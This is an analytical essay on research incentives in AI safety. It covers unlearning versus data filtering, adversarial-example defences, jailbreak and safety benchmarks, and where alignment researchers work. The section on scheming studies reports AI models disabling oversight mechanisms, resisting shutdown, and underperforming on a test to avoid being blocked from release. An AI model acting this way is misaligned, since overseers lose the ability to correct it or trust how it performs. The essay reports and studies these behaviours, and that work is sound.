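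In *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, Thaker and colleagues (2024) either told the model in the prompt not to discuss the subject or filtered its inputs and outputs. These guardrails are much simpler than changing the model, yet they were highly effective on several popular unlearning benchmarks. Thaker and colleagues recommended them as a sanity check even for people who would never deploy them, because a benchmark on which a prompt does well may not measure forgetting.

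Later that year, Thaker and other colleagues argued in *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* (2024) that many benchmarks share properties that can make progress look misleadingly good. For example, if questions about the forgotten subject are in one list and all other questions are in another, a method can score well by telling the lists apart.

Guardrails aren't a full substitute for unlearning, because they leave the knowledge in the model and anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without them. They may be enough for a company that keeps its weights private. *GUARD* calls its method unlearning, but the method is an elaborate guardrail that detects requests for the forgotten material and restricts the model's wording as it writes. The label and the added complexity may mean that a plain filter is hard to publish, or only that the plain version had faults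 worth fixing.

### Filtering from the start

*Deep Ignorance* came from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The researchers wanted to keep a model ignorant of weapons-related biology, and used WMDP as a stand-in for that knowledge. EleutherAI's shorter account of the project, also titled *Deep Ignorance*, gives the size of the filtering pipeline's word list and of the corpus.

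1. A language model picked out key terms from 24,453 documents on the unwanted subject, which gave a blocklist of about 6,000 terms.
2. A program searched more than 400 million training documents for those terms. About 92 per cent had fewer than two and stayed in the training data with no further check.
3. A small classifier read the rest and estimated how likely each was to contain the unwanted knowledge. The researchers had trained it on 198,184 labelled examples, including ordinary biology, so that it wouldn't throw out every document that mentioned a pathogen. Documents above a set threshold were out.
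4. The researchers trained new models from scratch on what was left. They repeated a little of the data so that every model, filtered or not, saw 550 billion tokens.

One version of the filter skipped the classifier and dropped every document with two or more blocked terms, a method with almost no novelty. It removed 8.4 per cent of the main corpus and 9.4 per cent of the data for the last stage of training.

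The models had 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models did no better than chance on the unwanted biology when they had to score each answer without seeing the alternatives. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, circuit breaking suppressed the knowledge slightly better than filtering did. Neither approach harmed general abilities much.

Filtering was far more durable. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of deliberate retraining on about 300 million tokens of text on the subject, more than ten times what the best earlier safeguards had survived. O'Brien and colleagues admit that this isn't much in absolute terms, since someone able to run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They think the main obstacle would be a shortage of good material, since even WMDP's harmless datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make.

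The classifier added 0.83 per cent to the computation needed for training, which is a fair measure of the added burden for a developer who is about to train a model anyway. But the filtering run still occupied 80 high-end GPUs for a day and a half, and a research group without a training run of its own also has to pay for the training itself.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried a cleverer addition to filtering. They had a language model rewrite the biology documents with false information and mixed the results into the training data, expecting the resulting model to be harder to retrain. They found no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and the false documents often increased the model's score on questions about the unwanted knowledge. They suspect that biology-sounding text helped the model exploit weaknesses in the test.

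Filtering has several limits:

- A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in its prompt or that it finds with a search tool. Circuit breaking gave some protection here, and the two defences together did better than either alone.
- Filtering out toxic text has worked less well. In other studies of small models, it sometimes made them easier to provoke. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering suits precise facts found in few documents, and fails for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a harmful request.
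- The models were weaker than others of their size and had no training as chatbots. The tests covered one subject.

O'Brien later warned in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that filtering alone can't make open-weight models safe, and he worried that companies were treating it as if it could.

ICLR published *Deep Ignorance* in 2026, so reviewers will accept a paper built around a blocklist. The paper was still novel, because nobody had publicly tested this kind of filtering at such a scale and its effects were surprisingly durable. A second team that repeated the work on chemistry would have a weaker case for publication.

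### What AI companies found

The same month, Anthropic reported a similar experiment in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), which compared several ways to detect text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A large model given written instructions did best on the test documents, but it was too expensive to run on all the training data. The team used a small fine-tuned classifier instead, then tried having the large model recheck the text the classifier flagged. This two-step filter slightly raised the trained model's score on harmful questions, so they went back to the small classifier alone.

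With that filter, accuracy on the harmful questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, with no significant loss elsewhere. Anthropic described this as a 33 per cent reduction, because guessing scores 25 per cent and the filter removed 2.9 of the 8.7 points above that. The unfiltered model had so little knowledge of the subject that there wasn't much to remove. Chen and colleagues also proposed filtering out papers that describe how an AI system could deceive people or cheat in training, which would apply the method to alignment rather than misuse.

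An Anthropic employee who works on misuse later explained why the company had not relied on filtering training data to guard against chemical and biological weapons. Removing only the most specific documents had little effect on what its models could do, and removing enough to matter would probably have made them much worse at science. Models that search the web can also find information that was left out of their training data. A co-author of *Deep Ignorance* replied that Anthropic hadn't said how carefully it had filtered, whether it had replaced the missing documents with harmless biology, or which tests it had used. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether filtering fails in large models or whether Anthropic's attempt was flawed.

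Rathi and Radford's results suggest the opposite. They removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, which suppressed the unwanted ability just as much while doing less damage to other abilities. They tried to remove medical knowledge from models trained across a hundredfold range of computing power, and the filter worked better as the models grew. For the largest, it was as if learning medicine took 7,000 times as much computing power. If the same holds for weapons, filtering is a simple, scalable method in the sense of the bitter lesson. But these models were far smaller than the ones Anthropic sells, and they had no search tools.

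Companies were filtering training data before any of this appeared. Goldman (2025) reports in *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* that OpenAI reused filters from GPT-4o when it trained its 2025 open-weight model. O'Brien and colleagues list other developers that mention filtering for harmful content, but observe that none gives precise details of what it removed or whether the filtering worked.

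The clearest published figures from a deployed model come from the Chinese company Moonshot, which launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own services in October 2026 and planned to release the weights for public download by 4 November. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model's hacking ability had grown as a side effect of training on general coding data and tasks. Moonshot removed security-related material from the later stages of training and kept the ordinary programming material. It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, allowing three attempts to exploit each.

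Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the released version solved 81 per cent of the tasks, while a version trained without the filtering solved 90.5 per cent. The previous model, K3, had solved 33.3 per cent. Filtering therefore doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement since K3.

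The effect is modest, but this was not a fair test of filtering from the start. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with more training, so it kept whatever K3 had already learned about security. Hacking is also close to ordinary programming. A model that can find and fix a bug has most of the skills it needs to exploit one, and Moonshot was not going to remove programming skills from a model meant for coding.

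### Computing power as the rival explanation

Stella Biderman runs EleutherAI and had the idea for *Deep Ignorance*. According to Goldman, she said that public research of this kind is rare because it takes more money and time than most academic and non-profit groups have, while companies that can afford it keep their methods secret. EleutherAI used donated GPUs to develop its filters. It wanted to study how filtering changes with model size, but lacked the computing power.

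A rough calculation supports Biderman. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so one *Deep Ignorance* model needs 6 × 6.9 billion × 550 billion, or 2.3 × 10²² operations. A modern GPU that manages 400 trillion useful operations a second would need about 16,000 hours. At $2 to $3 an hour, that is $32,000 to $47,000 per model, and a study needs at least one filtered and one unfiltered model. Li's comparison of 20 preference-training methods took 235 GPU-hours in total, about 1.5 per cent of the GPU time needed to train one of these models. A student therefore has good reason to choose a new unlearning loss over filtering, even without a reward for novelty.

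But computing power is only part of the explanation. By the same rule, training a model with 500 million parameters on 10 billion tokens would take about 21 GPU-hours, which almost any department can afford. Such a model would learn almost nothing about weapons, so there would be no dangerous knowledge to filter out. It could still learn some medicine or chess, and researchers could have used those subjects as stand-ins to test filtering years ago. O'Brien and colleagues cite a few filtering experiments with small models, mostly from 2025.

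Leaving guardrails out of a comparison is even harder to explain by a lack of compute, because writing a prompt takes less compute than any unlearning method. Researchers who left them out may have wanted a new method to look good, or may have been working on open-weight models or privacy, where guardrails don't solve the problem. Thaker and colleagues advise including guardrails, which suggests that the omission was common but doesn't show why it happened.

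Companies' choices don't clearly favor one explanation either. Those that filtered early had plenty of computing power and didn't need to impress reviewers, so both explanations predict what they did. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a developer that trained its own model and removed personal data and sexual content from the training text, but left filtering for specific harms to future work. For safety, it trained a second model and merged the two using multi-teacher on-policy distillation. This developer had the computing power to train from the start, but perhaps it expected more from training afterwards or didn't want to lose useful scientific knowledge.

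Several kinds of evidence would separate the explanations better:

- Public computing centres often have more applicants than capacity. If one chose among qualified unlearning groups by lottery, researchers could see what the winners did with the extra hours. A move to filtering would point to cost, and a run of larger experiments with new unlearning losses would point to novelty or habit.
- Conference reviews could show whether reviewers call filtering papers unoriginal more often than unlearning papers with equally careful experiments. This would need the rejected papers too.
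- A survey of unlearning papers could count how many included a guardrail when one would have met the stated goal. Cost can't excuse its absence.
- Filtering at small scale could be compared over time with other pretraining research of the same cost. If academics trained many small models for other purposes but hardly ever to test safety filters, money wasn't the main obstacle.

On present evidence, cost probably explains most of the shortage of large filtering experiments outside companies. Novelty incentives are a more plausible explanation for the missing guardrails and small-scale studies, though nobody has measured their effect there.

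### When retraining is impossible

Unlearning would be worth studying even if filtering cost nothing. A developer may discover that a model has a dangerous ability only after an expensive training run. A person may ask a company to delete private data, and the company can't train a new model for every request. Many organisations also adapt models that somebody else trained, and they can't change the original data. Moonshot was partly in this position with K3, since cleaning its earliest training data would have meant retraining a model of nearly 3 trillion parameters.

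Unlearning can't fix copies of a model that people have already downloaded, but it can change the next release. It can also limit a model's use of unwanted facts supplied in the prompt, which filtering can't do. O'Brien and colleagues showed this with circuit breaking.

O'Brien thinks some problems need novel research more than others. In another post in the same series, O'Brien argued that simple changes to pretraining are an easy way to make progress and deserve far more effort. But O'Brien thinks the field needs more science to deal with open-weight models that can reason about dangerous material they are given, and that scaling up known techniques won't be enough.

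## Case history: how adversarial examples and safety benchmarks framed the problem

Unlearning benchmarks let researchers compare methods without asking whether unlearning was the right defence. Something similar happened on a much larger scale with adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. Researchers found that changes too small for a person to notice could make an image classifier name the wrong object in a photograph. Thousands of papers followed, most of them about image classifiers. Most of the papers that proposed defences adopted the same precise rule about what an attacker may do. This let researchers compare defences using a common score, but few real attackers would have kept to the rule.

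### The rule about small changes

Under the standard rule, the attacker gets a randomly chosen image and may alter it by at most a small amount, ε. In the most common version, no colour value in the image may change by more than ε. Researchers then score a classifier f by its robust accuracy:

robust accuracy = share of test images x for which f(x + δ) = y whenever every |δᵢ| ≤ ε

Here y is the correct label and δ is the list of changes to the colour values. On CIFAR-10, a popular set of small photographs, ε is usually 8/255. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so each can change by up to 8, and a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128.

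Normally somebody has to label every image in a test. The rule allows only changes too small to turn a cat into a dog, so the altered copies keep the original label and researchers can test a model on them without labelling them again. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) explain in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that the researchers who introduced the rule meant it as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that its solution would carry over to other problems.

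Defences against adversarial examples turned out to be hard to evaluate. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and if each can take 17 different levels, the number of possible altered copies has 3,780 digits. Nobody can check them all, so researchers use a program to search for a change that fools the model. If the search finds one, the model has failed on that image, but if it finds none, either the model is robust or the search was poor. A weak search makes a defence look better than it is, just as a badly tuned baseline makes a new method look better than it is.

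### Whether anyone would attack this way

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would have to keep their changes imperceptible, and found no convincing example. Papers often mentioned a stop sign altered so subtly that only a self-driving car would misread it, but a vandal could more easily knock the sign over, and the car has to cope with missing signs anyway. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture as much as viewers will tolerate, and spammers don't start from someone else's image.

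The rule is also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel changes many colour values by far more than ε, but hardly anyone will see the difference. An attacker who can choose the image doesn't need to alter it, because every classifier gets some ordinary images wrong. Many defences made this easier by increasing the number of ordinary mistakes. Gilmer and colleagues also tested the leading defence for handwritten digits, which nobody had broken under the standard rule. When they allowed large changes that left the digit legible, the defence classified none of the images correctly.

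Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of Gilmer's who had helped to introduce the measure, disagreed with part of the argument. He thought that ordinary test images don't represent real conditions either, and that errors matter more when an attacker can find them predictably and reuse them. Small changes are also worth studying for reasons unrelated to security. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, point out that such changes can reduce a classifier's accuracy from superhuman to no better than guessing, which suggests that it makes decisions in a fundamentally different way from people.

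These reasons justify some of the research, but not the papers that Gilmer and colleagues were criticising, whose stated justification was the threat to real systems. Organisations that use machine learning seem to have been unconvinced by that threat. *Ares* (2022), which presents a tool for simulating attackers and defenders, cites a survey in which most organisations knew about adversarial examples but had no tools for dealing with them and found the subject futuristic.

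### Defences that failed when others tested them

Even under the standard rule, many published defences didn't work. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, re-evaluated nine that ICLR had accepted that year. Six failed completely and a seventh failed in part. The usual search programs follow the gradient, which shows how the model's error would respond to a small change in each colour value. All seven defences made the gradient useless, so the searches in the original papers missed images that fooled the models, and better searches found them.

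Athalye and colleagues could not refute the claims made for adversarial training, one of the plainest defences. It chooses the model's weights θ to minimise the average over the training images of

max L(x + δ, y; θ), taken over all changes δ that the rule allows

where L is the model's error. In practice, a program looks for the worst allowed change to each image, and training adjusts the weights until the model classifies the altered image correctly. In the re-evaluation, the resulting model was right on 47 per cent of altered CIFAR-10 images.

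Two years later, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined 13 more defences from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. In 2017 almost no authors had designed a test specifically for their own defence, but by 2020 nearly all did. All 13 defences still failed, and most added no robustness. The tools for a proper test already existed, but authors had often reused a test that had defeated an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Many papers also claimed that their defence worked better in combination with adversarial training, but many of these combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone.

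Tramèr and colleagues picked the 13 defences for variety, one for each idea, so the result doesn't give a failure rate for the whole literature. The failures themselves are hard to dispute. Every team but one acknowledged them, and that team didn't reply.

This is some of the best evidence for the complaint about elaborate methods. Reviewers at three leading conferences accepted a series of inventive defences that didn't work, while a plain one held up. But even if nobody rewarded novelty, authors would have a reason not to search hard for images that fool their own defence, because every one they miss raises their score. Reviewers, who had only a few weeks, were also unlikely to catch the mistake because each defence needed its own test.

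### A common test and a plain method

By 2020 there were more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples, and it was often unclear which defences improved anything. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) replaced researchers' own tests of their defences with a standard one. It runs the same four searches for adversarial examples on every model, with no settings to adjust, and publishes the results on a leaderboard. It also flags results that look unreliable, so that somebody can test the model further. One paper had reported a robust accuracy of 52.4 per cent. The standard test gave 18.5 per cent, and a more persistent search gave 7.4 per cent.

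The best entries were still versions of adversarial training, with additions such as extra data and averaging the model's weights. The top score on CIFAR-10 was 66.6 per cent in 2021. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) listed the best model at 75.3 per cent in July 2026. These figures are only roughly comparable with the 47 per cent that Athalye and colleagues measured, because the searches have changed since then. But this simple method clearly kept improving as researchers gave it more data, while most of the more sophisticated methods failed when tested.

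The leaderboard's admission rules contributed to that outcome. RobustBench excludes models that behave randomly and some other types that standard searches can't test reliably, so even a good defence of those types would never appear there. Croce and colleagues acknowledge this possible bias.

A leaderboard for robustness can also hide how much accuracy models lose on ordinary images when they are made robust. Bunzel found that papers on adversarial training rarely say how accurate an undefended model would have been on those images. On CIFAR-10, defended models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate than undefended ones with the same or a similar design. The most robust model gets 93.6 per cent of ordinary images right, compared with 99.5 per cent for the best undefended model of any design.

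Whether that is a good trade depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose the undefended model gets every attacked image wrong and a share q of images comes from attackers. The defended model is then more accurate overall if 75.3q > 5.9(1 − q), or when q exceeds about 7 per cent. Few services are attacked that often, although one successful attack may do far more harm than an ordinary mistake. The calculation also assumes that attackers keep their changes to each image within ε.

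### From images to language models

Researchers working on language models mostly dropped the rule and lost the common score as a result. In *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that the small-change problem remains largely unsolved after a decade and that the problems now replacing it are harder to define, solve and evaluate. In the version ICML published in 2026, they apply this argument to six areas, including jailbreaks and unlearning.

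There is no formal definition of a harmful answer to a jailbreak, so researchers usually have another language model judge. A defence that filters answers much as the judge does can then get a nearly perfect score while letting through whatever the judge also misses. Attackers can write anything they like, and human experts still find worse failures than search programs do, so defenders can't generate the hardest tests automatically. Companies also update their models without notice, so a second team may unknowingly test a different system.

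One objection is that newer models seem harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true on average, but most models still produce harmful answers when someone tries hard enough. Another objection is that the field has moved from a toy problem to real ones, as Gilmer and colleagues had urged. Rando and colleagues want to keep the two kinds of work separate. They think demonstrating a vulnerability in a real product is useful even if nobody can measure it precisely, but that researchers who want to understand the phenomenon should choose narrow, formal problems on which they can tell whether they are making progress.

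That is a partial defence of ε from people with long experience of its failings, since Carlini worked on both re-evaluations and Tramèr led the second. Because of this overlap, their pessimism doesn't independently confirm the earlier studies.

### Safety benchmarks that track capability

Developers often report scores on safety benchmarks when they release a language model. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether these scores measure anything besides general capability. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning and put all the tests on a common scale. Each model's capability score was

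c = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

where the z's are its results and the weights w are the ones that spread the models out as much as possible. This single number captured 71 per cent of the variation in the results. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

| Benchmark | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with capability |
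|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages (used in research on supervising stronger models) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving the kind of answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes against other models | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
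| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding stereotypes when the facts are unclear | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the answer a user favours | −0.67 |

For comparison, two capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other. A company could therefore train a larger model, get a higher TruthfulQA score and announce progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. A benchmark's correlation with capability can also depend heavily on which questions are scored. BBQ also has questions with a clear answer, included only for contrast. Scores on these questions have a correlation of 0.77 with capability, yet developers have reported them as evidence of safety.

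A high correlation doesn't make a benchmark worthless. If larger models repeat fewer falsehoods, their users benefit whatever the cause. The companies with the most capable models may also do the most safety training, which would produce a correlation even if capability contributed nothing. The sample of 26 models is also small. If the models were independent, an observed correlation of 0.62 would be compatible with a true value from about 0.3 to 0.8, but models from the same family aren't independent. As Ren and colleagues point out, a low correlation doesn't guarantee quality either, since even a benchmark that scored models at random would have a low correlation.

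Their proposed standard, which counts work as safety research only if its goals are measurably separate from general capability, could also work against simple scalable methods. Preference training made models both more useful and better behaved, so a strict reading would exclude much of it. The chatbot team's work from the introduction would still qualify, because the team was trying to stop a model from agreeing with users' mistakes, and more capable models did worse on the sycophancy benchmark.

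Ren and colleagues asked the makers of future safety benchmarks to report these correlations. Whether later benchmarks do better is still in dispute. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) wrote in *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* that the field has yet to establish that scores track progress on safety as they once tracked progress on capability. They argue that people have to decide together what counts as aligned or safe, whereas a translation or vision task has a correct answer regardless of who judges it. This is an argument rather than a new measurement. A benchmark can also have flaws that a correlation wouldn't reveal. On WMDP, for example, always choosing the longest answer scored well above chance.

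### Scheming and the ape-language experiments

Studies of scheming are much closer to the danger that worries alignment researchers, but they lack an agreed measure. An AI system schemes if it covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers don't want. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

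A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Koko, a gorilla, learned more than 1,000 signs. Researchers wrote down the most impressive episodes and seldom considered how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped for similar success with a chimpanzee called Nim, but decided to document every session and count the signs. The recordings showed that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" was a string of repeated requests for an orange. After Terrace published these results, funders withdrew from the field.

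Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, see the same reliance on striking anecdotes in studies of scheming. In one experiment, researchers told models to achieve a goal at all costs, then let them discover that their developers wanted something else. Some models disabled an oversight mechanism. They may have been scheming or obeying an emphatic instruction, and distinguishing the two takes further runs with a weaker instruction or none. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes Summerfield and colleagues' warning that a small, tight-knit group writes most of these papers and may be biased towards seeing rogue behaviour.

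The charge applies to some studies more than others. In one experiment that Summerfield and colleagues describe, researchers compared a model's results on a mathematics test with and without the information that a high score would prevent its release, and the model did worse with it. Alignment researchers can also change one sentence and rerun an experiment hundreds of times, which nobody could do with Washoe, so they can correct mistakes more easily and have less excuse for leaving out controls.

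Some researchers reply that controls matter less when the aim is to find violations. If a developer says a model always follows certain rules, one clear counterexample refutes the claim, just as one successful attack refutes a defence against adversarial examples. But a counterexample doesn't show how often the model misbehaves or why, and calling the behaviour "scheming" is a claim about why it happens.

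Experiments with better controls have since suggested that safety tests can make a model look either more or less dangerous than it is. Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped resisting shutdown when given clearer instructions, so its resistance looks more like confusion than scheming, although Summerfield and colleagues mention models that overrode a shutdown even when explicitly told not to. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more once researchers suppressed its awareness of being tested, so the original test had made it look safer than it was.

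### What framing explains

Rewards for new methods help to explain why conferences published so many kinds of defence against adversarial examples, but not why nearly all of those defences addressed the same problem with the same ε. A researcher who wanted to be original could have posed a more realistic problem, but would first have had to persuade reviewers that it mattered. The standard problem already came with data, a score and competing methods to beat. Gilmer and colleagues took the number of papers as a sign that quantifiable rules make follow-up research easier. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) recommend building safety benchmarks for much the same reason. A good benchmark, they argue, makes a goal concrete and attracts a large community to it.

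A poorly framed problem can misdirect research on simple methods as easily as research on elaborate ones. If reviewers had rewarded only robust accuracy, and not novelty, researchers would probably have settled on adversarial training sooner and avoided many failed defences. But they would still have been protecting classifiers only from attackers who keep their perturbations within ε. Similarly, when a safety benchmark mainly measures capability, the simplest way to raise the score is to train a larger model.

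An established benchmark can also hold back ambitious work. Lotfi and colleagues point out that older methods have already had years of tuning, while a new approach has to match their results at once. Their example is machine translation, where researchers had tried neural networks by 1997 but statistical systems dominated for many years afterwards. But neural translation also needed more data and computing power than anyone had in 1997, so the benchmarks may have caused little of the delay.

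The scheming studies need a different explanation because they had no standard score to improve. They drew attention mostly because their results were surprising, but also because the danger was serious. A precise measure would make the results easier to check, but as the history of ε shows, researchers could then spend a decade improving the score without learning much about the danger. Somebody has to keep testing whether the measure still fits the threat and propose a better one when it doesn't, but this work earns little reward wherever venues reject papers whose main contribution is a benchmark.

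## What alignment researchers, employers and funders report

Conference reviewers have the most power over people who need accepted papers to get a degree, a job or a grant. Only some alignment researchers are in that position. Many work for companies, non-profits or governments, which value research for their own reasons. People in all of these places have said publicly what they think the field rewards, and some of them contradict each other.

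### Where alignment researchers work

Estimates of the field's size depend heavily on whom they include. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) used organisations' staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications to estimate that 604 people were working full-time on technical AI safety. The table below splits them by type of organisation, although a few organisations could go in more than one row.

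| Employer | Researchers | Share | Largest entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-profits | 254 | 42% | METR (31), Apart Research (30), MATS (20) |
| Companies | 163 | 27% | Anthropic (40), Google DeepMind (30), Goodfire (29) |
| Universities | 136 | 23% | Stanford Center for AI Safety (20), David Krueger's group (15) |
| Governments | 51 | 8% | UK AI Security Institute (50) |

The real numbers are probably higher. One reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. The 2025 update raised the figures for earlier years, and another reader calculated from those revisions that the current total could be 50 to 100 per cent too low.

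Company staff may be the largest omission, since the list has only 85 people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind combined. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at those three companies and xAI, or 3.4 per cent of their staff, according to *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of Olson's column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026). That total may include people who moderate content or write policy. If all 373 belonged on the list, the universities' share would fall to about 15 per cent.

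Conference papers give the opposite impression. A language model classed 999 of the papers ICLR and ICML accepted in 2026, or 8.3 per cent, as AI safety research, based on their titles and abstracts. In 2019 the figure for the three main conferences was nine papers, or 0.3 per cent. Analysts could check the full text of 954 of the 2026 safety papers, and only about 150 had a link to a dedicated safety organisation or funder. Most safety papers at these conferences therefore seem to come from people outside the dedicated community, many of them presumably at universities.

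The two counts differ because the first covers people whose main job is safety, while the second includes a student who writes one paper on jailbreaks and moves on. Conference rewards probably influence most of the published papers but a smaller share of the people who work on alignment full-time. But they also reach beyond universities. MATS, the training programme for newcomers, led 48 of the safety papers accepted since 2019, more than any other organisation the analysts tracked. Transformer reported in late 2025 that applications to MATS had grown about twentyfold in three years. This competition gives newcomers a reason to get papers accepted even if they never want a university job.

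Research on control, which means preventing a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned, hardly appears at these conferences. Of 2,328 safety papers since 2019, only nine were about control, compared with 657 about interpretability. Yet control is the main subject of Redwood Research, a well-known non-profit.

### What companies reward

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected safety papers that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published from January 2022 to July 2024. They searched the companies' websites, along with preprints whose first author worked at one of the companies. They found 80 papers and sorted them by hand into 11 approaches, choosing the best fit when a paper belonged to several.

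Thirty-one papers were about improving human feedback, which includes preference training. Nineteen were about mechanistic interpretability, 10 about robustness and 9 about tests for dangerous abilities. The remaining 11 were spread over five other approaches, and no paper covered control or the risks of AI systems interacting with each other.

Delaney and colleagues then considered how each approach might benefit a company by improving its reputation, making it easier to comply with regulations or making its products more useful. Preference training makes a chatbot more helpful and less likely to offend people, so a company has good reasons to pay for it. Delaney and colleagues didn't expect companies to become much more interested in three neglected approaches: interactions between AI systems, designs that are safe from the outset, and "model organisms", which are models that researchers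 deliberately make deceptive or otherwise misaligned to study them.

So commercial incentives can explain some of the field's choice of subjects without any novelty premium. They explain the 31 papers on human feedback better than the 19 on interpretability, which had few commercial uses at the time. Researchers' own values, which Delaney and colleagues left out of their analysis, may matter more for interpretability. The counts are more than two years old, omit any work the companies didn't write up as a paper, and don't show whether researchers used simple or elaborate methods.

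*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five companies and six American universities. The universities published about twice as many as the companies, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received more citations for their papers than any of the universities. Academics who want citations therefore have a reason to work on subjects that companies have made popular.

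Strauss and colleagues blame commercial pressure for the companies' neglect of problems that appear after a product's release. Only 4 per cent of company papers dealt with subjects such as misinformation, persuasion or the use of AI in medicine. But the figure for universities, which don't sell chatbots, was only 6 per cent. Part of the reason may be that outsiders can't get data on how people use these products, as Strauss and colleagues point out. The lack of data would discourage academics from studying these problems even if reviewers welcomed such work.

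### What companies allow researchers to publish

Companies can also stop their researchers from publishing. A former OpenAI employee, speaking anonymously to Transformer, described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who checked papers and blog posts for anything unflattering. The former employee said that most comments from outside the research team were about appearances rather than rigour, and that the checks affected which projects people took on, because nobody wants to spend months on something the company won't release. A former OpenAI researcher also told Transformer that claims about how good AI will be faced a much lower bar than claims about its downsides.

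This kind of review would distort the published record differently from a novelty premium. Conferences favor surprising results, but a company may not want to publish one that shows its own model misbehaving. An unsurprising test confirming that the model is safe should pass review easily. Companies also have better reasons to withhold research. Delaney and colleagues mention that some safety results could help attackers or make a competitor's models more capable.

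The evidence about OpenAI is thin because it comes from anonymous former staff. Jacob Hilton, who worked there from 2018 to 2023, remembered being fairly well insulated from commercial demands but suspected this would be harder now. Google DeepMind did release its disappointing results on sparse autoencoders, though these concerned a research tool rather than a product.

### Non-profits and forums

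Non-profit researchers depend on a small number of donors. The largest is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which gave more than $205 million to groups working on the risks of advanced AI between January 2024 and late 2025, according to Transformer, a publication it also funds. Applicants have to convince a grantmaker who may already know them, instead of three anonymous reviewers. A good reputation among insiders also helps people get jobs. Alex Altair, who had recently vetted applicants for a small research team, told Transformer that it was much easier to take on someone familiar than to assess a stranger.

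Many of these researchers think conferences are too slow. Adam Gleave, who founded the non-profit FAR.AI, said that people have usually seen the big papers on Twitter before a conference starts, which weakens the incentive to submit them. But skipping peer review doesn't remove the reward for novelty, because people on social media also tend to share surprising results.

Some researchers publish mainly on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with people who worry about advanced AI, or on its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum. Both offer fast, detailed discussion. Even researchers with professional jobs in alignment have to earn the trust of existing members to join the Alignment Forum, for example by posting a lot of good alignment work on LessWrong.

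One LessWrong commenter argued that these sites have no established standards of rigour, so fashion and celebrity influence which research people value. A writer can then gain status by announcing a new research direction, inventing terms, using impressive mathematics that leads to no useful claim, or winning the approval of insiders.

If the commenter is right, forums mostly reward new problems, whereas critics of conferences complain about the emphasis on new methods. A post can succeed by giving a worry a memorable name, without proposing a technique. The commenter offered no examples or counts. They also thought many writers would hold back because they consider the subject too important to clutter for the sake of a career. Someone could test the argument by checking how many newly coined terms other researchers still use two years later. Forums also publish some work that conferences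 tend to discourage, such as informal notes on negative results.

David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, has tried to persuade forum writers to take academia more seriously. In a 2023 post, Krueger listed the reasons non-academic safety researchers gave for not publishing at machine learning venues. They said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write such papers, and were too busy or didn't want to. Krueger warned that unsupported claims on LessWrong led established academics to dismiss its users as confident and ignorant.

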